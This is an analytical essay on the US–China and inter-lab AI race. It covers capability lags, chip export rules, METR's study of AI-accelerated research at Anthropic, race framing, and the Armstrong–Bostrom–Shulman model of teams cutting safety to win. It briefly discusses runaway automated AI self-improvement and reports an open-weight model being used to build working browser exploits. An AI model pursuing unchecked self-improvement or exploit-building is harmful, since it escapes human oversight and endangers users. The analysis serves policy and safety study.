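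An AI model's visible ability can jump while its underlying performance improves smoothly. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will almost never finish. At 99% it will finish about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A user might conclude that the model had suddenly become able to do the task, although its error rate had been falling for years.

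A new product can have the same effect. Epoch AI's measurements include a GPT-3.5 result from March 2022. Most people first noticed what such a model could do eight months later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

With the atomic bomb, the jumps in ideas, money and visible results all came within seven years. In AI, they have mostly come at different times. The public record so far gives little support for expecting a secret AI project to produce a decisive result all at once, as someone who takes the bomb as the model might.

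But smooth progress in the past doesn't rule out a sudden change. The most important threshold would be AI that can do AI research without people. If better methods help mainly when developers also add compute, such an AI might soon lack the chips to use its ideas. Ho therefore now considers runaway self-improvement less likely, but doesn't rule it out. An automated researcher might find methods that work well without more compute, or it might produce much better training data. Forethought adds that more compute could make entirely new methods worthwhile, in which case past rates of discovery would be a poor guide.

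### Who found the important ideas

Eight researchers wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer. Google published it, so anyone could build on it. The ten major developers that Mertens and colleagues list have all done so. They include Google's American rivals OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and 01.AI.

The evidence about scaling also came from several teams that published their results. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2017 that neural networks' errors fall predictably as the networks are trained on more data. Kaplan and nine co-authors published OpenAI's scaling laws for language models in 2020, and 22 researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla correction two years later. The correction illustrates how competition can help. A single national project that adopted the 2020 recipe, with nobody outside able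 to check it, might have gone on building models that were too large for their training text.

Some of the smaller improvements came from just one or two people. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight authors, was the only author of a 2020 paper on changing the calculations inside each layer, and many developers now use his version. Two researchers introduced a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range.

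None of this proves that a concentrated project would have been slower. The Google and OpenAI teams were small, but their companies could give them more computers than most universities had. Compute may also help researchers recognise a good idea. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs was only a few-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest experiments, and a laboratory that could run only experiments of that size might have overlooked a similar idea that performed slightly worse than the existing method at small scale. A project with far more chips could test more ideas at full size. This is probably the best argument for concentrating resources, but it supports giving researchers plenty of compute more than it supports secrecy or a single manager.

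The history may also become less relevant if more companies are as secretive as OpenAI was about o1, because the next idea as important as the Transformer could at first be known to only one company.

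## How long does a lead in AI last?

If one laboratory finds the next important idea and keeps it secret, its advantage lasts until the others catch up. The usual comparison is with the atomic bomb. The United States tested one in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years. For the hydrogen bomb, the gap depends on what counts as catching up. In November 1952 the United States tested a two-stage design, in which a fission bomb sets off a separate fusion charge. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its energy from fusion nine months later, but it didn't test a two-stage design until November 1955.

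Soviet scientists had a lot of help building the atomic bomb. Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, which described methods that had worked. The spy Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the plutonium design, which Soviet scientists copied closely. They still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took years. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, but that was not long enough for it to dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948. A follower in AI also needs expensive equipment, but it can train its next model on chips it already has.

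### How far behind the followers are

Leads in AI have been much shorter. Every model that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest early on. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024.

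For 2026, the best evidence comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May. The gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, a level Google had passed five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

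The gap is wider on some other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. The British government's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a bigger lag on tests whose questions are private.

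| Comparison | Period or date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| The same, hacking | August 2026 | 4–7 | Semafor |
| The same, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
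| The same, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| The same, public tests | Undated | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| The same, private tests | Undated | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

A six-month lag may not protect anyone for long. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

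### How researchers count the months

To calculate a lag, Epoch AI takes the follower's best model on a given day and looks up when the leader's best model was last at that level. It repeats this for every day in the period and averages the results.

The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. For the 2026 comparison, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It used a generous rule, under which an open-weight model had caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The eight-point gap suggests a slightly longer lag of about seven months, based on the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

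Developers also release models in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 when it came out on 20 January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 four months earlier, and the full o1 had scored 142.7 one month earlier. R1 was therefore between one and four months behind, depending on which model it is compared with, and a straight line between the two OpenAI models puts it about three months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 favours fitting smooth lines for this reason.

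Percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% and described it as largely closed. But eight points on Epoch AI's index is only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, and the top score took months to rise by that much.

Benchmarks can also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, which would explain why the models do worse on private ones. Good scores also don't guarantee that people will find a model useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that companies pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but if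 it is roughly right, the Chinese developers were further behind in January 2025 than their scores suggested and have since caught up more than the index shows.

A single company's lead can be much shorter than its country's. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led all other models in June 2026 with a score of 60 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. By 18 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, so Google led for three weeks at most. All three companies are American, so these changes did not affect which country was ahead.

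### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly so that competitors couldn't copy it. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, and Alibaba released one eight days later. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The same day, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained by similar methods.

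Four Chinese releases in about nine weeks suggest that the idea was fairly easy to reproduce once OpenAI had shown it worked. Researchers already knew how to reward a model for correct answers, and several Chinese companies had models strong enough to try it on. After R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately. This kind of training, called distillation, may have helped, but o1 hid its reasoning, which would have made it a poor source of examples.

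OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it the following April. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI had found no Chinese model that outscored o3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 outscored it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. Chinese developers thus matched the new kind of model within months but took longer to match the next improvement, which may have depended more on compute.

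### How advances spread

Publication is the fastest legal way for rivals to learn a leader's methods. American and Chinese laboratories both learned from DeepSeek's paper on R1, just as Google's rivals had learned from its paper on the transformer. Companies can prevent this by publishing less, as OpenAI did with o1, but they then lose the benefit of outsiders checking and improving their work.

AI laboratories can't easily stop employees from joining competitors. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar such moves. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, left Google for OpenAI and worked on its reasoning models. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Departing employees can't legally take files with them, but they remember which experiments failed, and that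 knowledge can save a new employer months.

Rivals may also make the same discovery independently, as DeepSeek and Moonshot may have done with parts of their training methods. This is likely when several teams have similar computers, read the same papers and face the same obstacles, and secrecy does not prevent it.

Distillation works only on models that a rival can use, so a company can limit it by blocking suspicious accounts or by keeping its best model to itself. Theft can also reach models that the company has not released. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A rival would need time to make use of stolen designs, but stolen weights would give it the finished model at once. It would still need chips to run the model,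 and might struggle to build a successor without knowing how the original was made.

### Chips and the November 2026 rule

A lead could last longer if followers know what to do but lack the compute to do it. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, though Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting chips.

The United States had banned exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, including chips shipped to third countries for Chinese use, but the ban didn't clearly cover renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that the export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers, according to National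 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the ban. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that the rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. Separately, most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

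The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s could perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek's R1 in about 11 weeks. Epoch AI's much rougher estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same chips three and a half years. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to repeat DeepSeek's 2025 work, but not enough to compete at today's frontier.

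It is too early to see any effect of the rule on the gap. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the government is taking comments until January. BIS's earlier support for a bill to clarify its authority over remote access could help anyone who challenges the rule in court. If the rule works, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, unless Chinese chipmakers or more efficient methods make up for the lost computing power.

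### Unreleased models and AI-assisted research

Public comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. A company can use such a model for its own research, and rivals can't distil it because they don't have access to it.

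In a small experiment, METR measured how much a better model can help researchers. It randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5, and asked them to speed up a program for training models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The experiment covered one well-defined task, while most research also involves deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish.

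METR also studied a whole company, Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Employees were still directing the research and mostly using AI as an assistant.

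METR's estimate depends heavily on what it compared. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most.

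Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others "a roadmap". His reason is plausible, and it suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals don't yet know everything it has learned.

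### What pulling away would look like

A faster leader doesn't necessarily gain a longer lead, because its rivals may speed up too. Suppose a follower is six months behind and only the leader doubles its pace. After a year the follower is nine months behind, but the difference in capability has tripled, from six months of progress at the old rate to 18. If both double their pace, the difference in capability stays the same and the lag shrinks to three months. Researchers therefore need to track both the lag in months and the gap in scores.

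A leader would be pulling away if both the gap in test scores and the lag in months kept growing through several of its rival's releases, on private tests as well as public ones. One strong model is not enough, since any new release widens the gap until the rival's next one. China's longest lag since 2023 was 14 months, so a lag that stayed above that would be a break with the past. For a single company, holding first place for a year would be a similar sign. The rise in the open-weight lag from three months to four is far too small to count as evidence.

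The most important lead might not appear in public scores. If a laboratory used a much stronger private model to build the next one, its released models could stay only a few months ahead while the lead of its private models grew. To detect this, outsiders would have to run the same tests on several companies' internal models, but METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

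## What do race and mission framings lead people to expect and do?

American AI models have led Chinese ones since at least 2023, but few Americans seem to know it. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many Americans think China is more advanced in AI as think the United States is, though many aren't sure. Voters, investors and officials act on what they believe about a race, so a description of AI can affect what happens even when it is wrong. Researchers have explained well how this could happen, but they have much less evidence of how often it does.

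### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists who study technology treat expectations as one of the causes of innovation. Harro van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that people turn promises about a technology into requirements. This promise–requirement cycle begins when someone makes a broad promise, such as cleaner water or smarter machines. Interested investors, officials and engineers translate it into specific demands, such as a working prototype within three years. Later they compare the results with those demands and strengthen, revise or abandon the promise, and the cycle starts again. By then companies have hired staff and governments have approved budgets, so people have made commitments to one another based on the original promise. Nerlich (2017) quotes van Lente and co-authors as writing that expectations help to build "mutually binding obligations and agendas".

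Competition speeds up the cycle. One of van Lente's cases was membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. People in the field kept asking what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding because they feared being left behind. Each firm took its rivals' spending as proof that membranes had a future, and the rivals took that firm's spending the same way. One interviewee counted van Lente's research as evidence too, reasoning that a university wouldn't study the history of something unimportant.

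OpenAI's history fits this pattern. Its 2018 charter made a broad promise that AGI would benefit everyone. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners turned that promise into Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. That April, investors agreed to give the company up to $40 billion more. OpenAI now owes its investors results, and its partners have to pay for the data centres whether or not AGI arrives.

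Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why the current cycle of AGI hype has lasted so long. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades if the product disappoints. "Deep hype" rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Hardly anyone can check that promise, so money and attention keep coming. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that help to sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would do, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. This uncertainty allows people to expect different things from AGI, such as enormous profits for an investor or a weapon for a general.

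This explains the appeal of a vague goal well, but the paper goes too far elsewhere. It calls AGI "not technically feasible", although it cites researchers on both sides of that question, including some who think language models are already AGI. AI has also improved a great deal since the sceptics it cites were writing. Belsunces Gonçalves counts warnings of catastrophe as hype along with promises of abundance, so it is hard to see how the paper would distinguish a sincere forecast about AGI from hype.

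The promised dates also haven't always moved further away. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. In 2024 Sam Altman expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and Dario Amodei thought AGI could come as early as 2026. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, expected AGI to begin arriving in 2030. People will be able to check these predictions fairly soon, which the theory of deep hype doesn't lead one to expect.

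### A date, a finish line, one winner and no limit on cost

Describing AI development as a mission encourages people to expect a target date and a definite end point. Calling it a race to a threshold also encourages them to expect a single winner, and to believe that almost any sacrifice is justified to win.

Kennedy could give Apollo a deadline because NASA had already studied how to reach the Moon. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps to AGI, but predicting a date for it still changes what people do. A government that expects AGI in 2028 may decide against a long programme of basic research because it would finish too late to matter. If 2028 passes without AGI, the government will have given up the research for nothing. Investors may also pull out, as they did when expert systems disappointed them in the 1980s.

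Since AGI has no agreed test, people who need a finish line have to choose one. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI would count as achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that figure, but a company could reach it with software that falls far short of people at most work. A government could likewise choose its own test, pass it and announce that it had won the race.

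People who expect a race to have only one winner see second place as worthless. To them, a laboratory that shares a safety method looks like it is helping an enemy, and a country that settles for using others' models well looks as if it has given up. So far, though, followers have matched the leaders' models within months, and companies in second or third place have attracted billions of dollars.

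People come to believe that any sacrifice is justified because they place such a high value on winning. Suppose an official values avoiding Chinese domination at $1,000 trillion. Reducing its probability by one percentage point would then be worth $10 trillion, and objections about copyright, electricity bills or safety testing would look trivial. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the $1,000 trillion figure, which nobody knows how to estimate.

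Framings don't always have these effects. The Trump administration compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but Congress refused the money the White House wanted for its new AI and quantum office. Congressional leaders were far more generous to the Manhattan Project during World War II, when they were much more afraid of losing.

### A model of racing and safety

If people believe that only the winner matters, they may take risks to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance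 of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken.

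1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level slightly below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *D*.
2. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
3. Overtaking pays when *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.
4. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

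With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The leader can't raise safety further without causing the follower to race. At a safety of 0.6, for example, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.4 from overtaking and 0.36 from holding back.

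Talk of a race could increase the danger in two ways. It could raise enmity by convincing each side that the other's victory would be intolerable. In the model, doubling enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 would cut the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. Talk of a race could also make the lead look smaller than it is. The model assumes that both teams know the true lead, but a leader that wrongly thought its lead was 0.1 would needlessly make the same cut in safety. Both changes together would reduce safety to 0.125.

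Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when the size of the lead is random. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams whose capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | Chance of disaster if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
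| 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of each other's progress. When teams can see that a contest is close, the leader has to cut its precautions sharply to stay ahead. This is consistent with the lesson of the missile gap, that governments should find out what a rival is doing before they race, because the model covers only teams that are ignorant or correct. In the missile gap the Americans were confident and wrong, and better information would have calmed them.

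### What the model leaves out

The model's most important assumption is that safety slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter suggests that teams will have to make their systems safe in some respects just to make them effective. This is true of faults that customers notice, since customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions. But the need to make systems effective gives companies much less reason to look for faults that would appear only in a far more capable system.

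The teams also race only once, for a single prize. Real laboratories release new models every few months and can learn from small accidents. But they are also tempted to cut corners on each release, so it isn't obvious whether a single race or a series of races is more dangerous.

A commenter in the same discussion wanted to add a government regulator. Suppose that, in the two-team case above with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a regulator forbids both teams to go below a safety level of 0.6. The leader can now choose 0.8, because the follower would have to break the rule to overtake it, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20%.

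If the rule applies only to the leader, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.4. Opponents of American regulation fear something like this when they say that China would overtake a country that restricted its own developers. In the model they are right about who would win, but the rule would also lower the chance of disaster from 80% to about 60%, because the leader would no longer cut its precautions to stay in front.

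The model is mainly useful for showing that beliefs about a rival can matter as much as the technology. Its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or rate a laboratory's precautions on a scale from 0 to 1. Experiments can test whether race language changes beliefs about a rival.

### Does race language change people's minds?

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in June 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter of them, the control group, read nothing more. The rest read one of three additional messages:

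- A nationalist message called for much more American investment in AI and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- A war-risk message warned of accidents and escalation, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- A common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who also hoped that people could create AI "for the good of the world".

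Everyone then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and the other was to work hard to cooperate with China even if America had to give up some advantages.

The nationalist message had no detectable effect. Support for military investment was 49% in the control group and 48% among people who read about China's Manhattan Project, and support for cooperation was 48.5% and 46% respectively. Only the war-risk message clearly changed opinion, and it reduced support for military investment. The results chapter, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports a 27% reduction, but the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, to 46%. The 27% appears to be the relative fall in the average answer, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2.

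The experiment doesn't show that race language has no effect. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared different messages about a race and couldn't show the effect of hearing about one for the first time. With about 500 people in each group, it could also have missed a real change of a few points. And it measured what the public thought straight after reading a short text, which may be a poor guide to how generals or chief executives respond to hearing such arguments for years.

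Many respondents saw no conflict between investing more in military AI and cooperating with China. Those who wanted more military AI were about as likely as other respondents to want cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people who want to warn the public about an arms race need to explain that military investment could make cooperation harder.

In the same survey, half the respondents rated American AI research and the other half rated China's. About 46% put American research above average or best in the world, and 53% said the same of China's. The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT and well before Washington began to talk about a race to AGI, which casts some doubt on the idea that recent speeches made Americans think China was ahead.

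Newer polls measure what people say they want, but they don't test how a message affects them. Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. Yet *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China. Many people who want America to win are also evidently willing to use a Chinese product. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* points out that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025.

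Politicians have often cited the race when opposing regulation. Swartz names President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks. But a politician can also cite the race to justify a decision made for other reasons. Sacks, for example, used DeepSeek's success to justify revoking an order that Trump had already promised to revoke. A case where the argument changed someone's decision would be better evidence. In the 1980s, for example, a congressional aide cited Japan and told DARPA's director to ask for more money than he had planned.

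### Can the framing make itself true?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Both could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance, and both could make conflict more likely. They worry that the talk can help start the race. If American leaders say the loser will be powerless, Chinese leaders have a reason to speed up, and Americans can then point to China's effort as proof they were right. They also consider other ways of describing the development of powerful AI that would encourage countries to work together.

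*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes the same loop. It also warns that if China's leaders believed they were about to fall permanently behind, they might try to stop everyone else, perhaps by attacking Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made.

The best evidence for such a loop comes from the chip industry. After the United States restricted chip exports, China limited its own exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. But China was responding more to American actions than to American rhetoric, and it had wanted its own chip industry for decades. The loop has hardly begun for AGI, which China's latest five-year plan barely mentions despite years of American talk about a race to build it.

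A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), calls the phrase "arms race" a performative act, meaning that using it helps to create the competition it describes. The thesis also concludes that countries are more likely to end up on a path to war when they compete over resources such as chips, talent and computing power. When leaders instead present the competition as necessary for the survival of their nation or regime, countries can gain reasons to cooperate, so the most alarming language may not always have the worst effects.

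Some rivalries are also real, and a government that avoids alarming language may fail to prepare for them. The Soviet bomb badly surprised American officials in 1949. Laboratories have secrets worth stealing, and Congress may not fund their protection unless it sees a threat. Werner dislikes the rhetoric but concedes that warnings about China are almost the only way to get both American parties to spend public money on technology. Werner also believes AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage.

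*Racing to the Precipice* offers a way to weigh these effects. Better security could extend the lead and so let the leader be more careful. But safety in the two-team case depends on the lead divided by enmity. If frightening people about China doubled enmity, security would have to double the lead to keep safety where it was. It would be better to argue for security by citing specific thefts, without claiming that the loser of the race will be powerless forever.

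### Is anyone free to slow down?

Anthropic has tested whether a leading company can slow down alone, which would be impossible if competition truly forced companies to race. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

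Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, so someone can evidently see AI development as a race and still decide to slow down. Anthropic also gave up something of value by slowing down, since the lead among AI companies can shift within weeks.

However, the delay may matter very little. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is much less than six weeks because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and the delay doesn't apply to its rivals. The episode therefore shows that a leading company can take a short pause, but not that it could sustain a long one. A better test will come if another laboratory overtakes Anthropic during the delay. Anthropic could then keep waiting or resume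 early, and its rivals could follow its example or take advantage of it.

A company that wants to slow down for longer needs some assurance that others will do the same. On the day of Amodei's announcement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

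Independent checks could work like the regulator in the two-team example, by stopping a follower from overtaking a more careful leader. But they would have to cover both, and the compact is still only a proposal. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but Trump opposed worldwide AI rules when he met Xi in Shenzhen that month. If the two countries stayed out, the compact would mostly bind governments whose companies are not close to the frontier.
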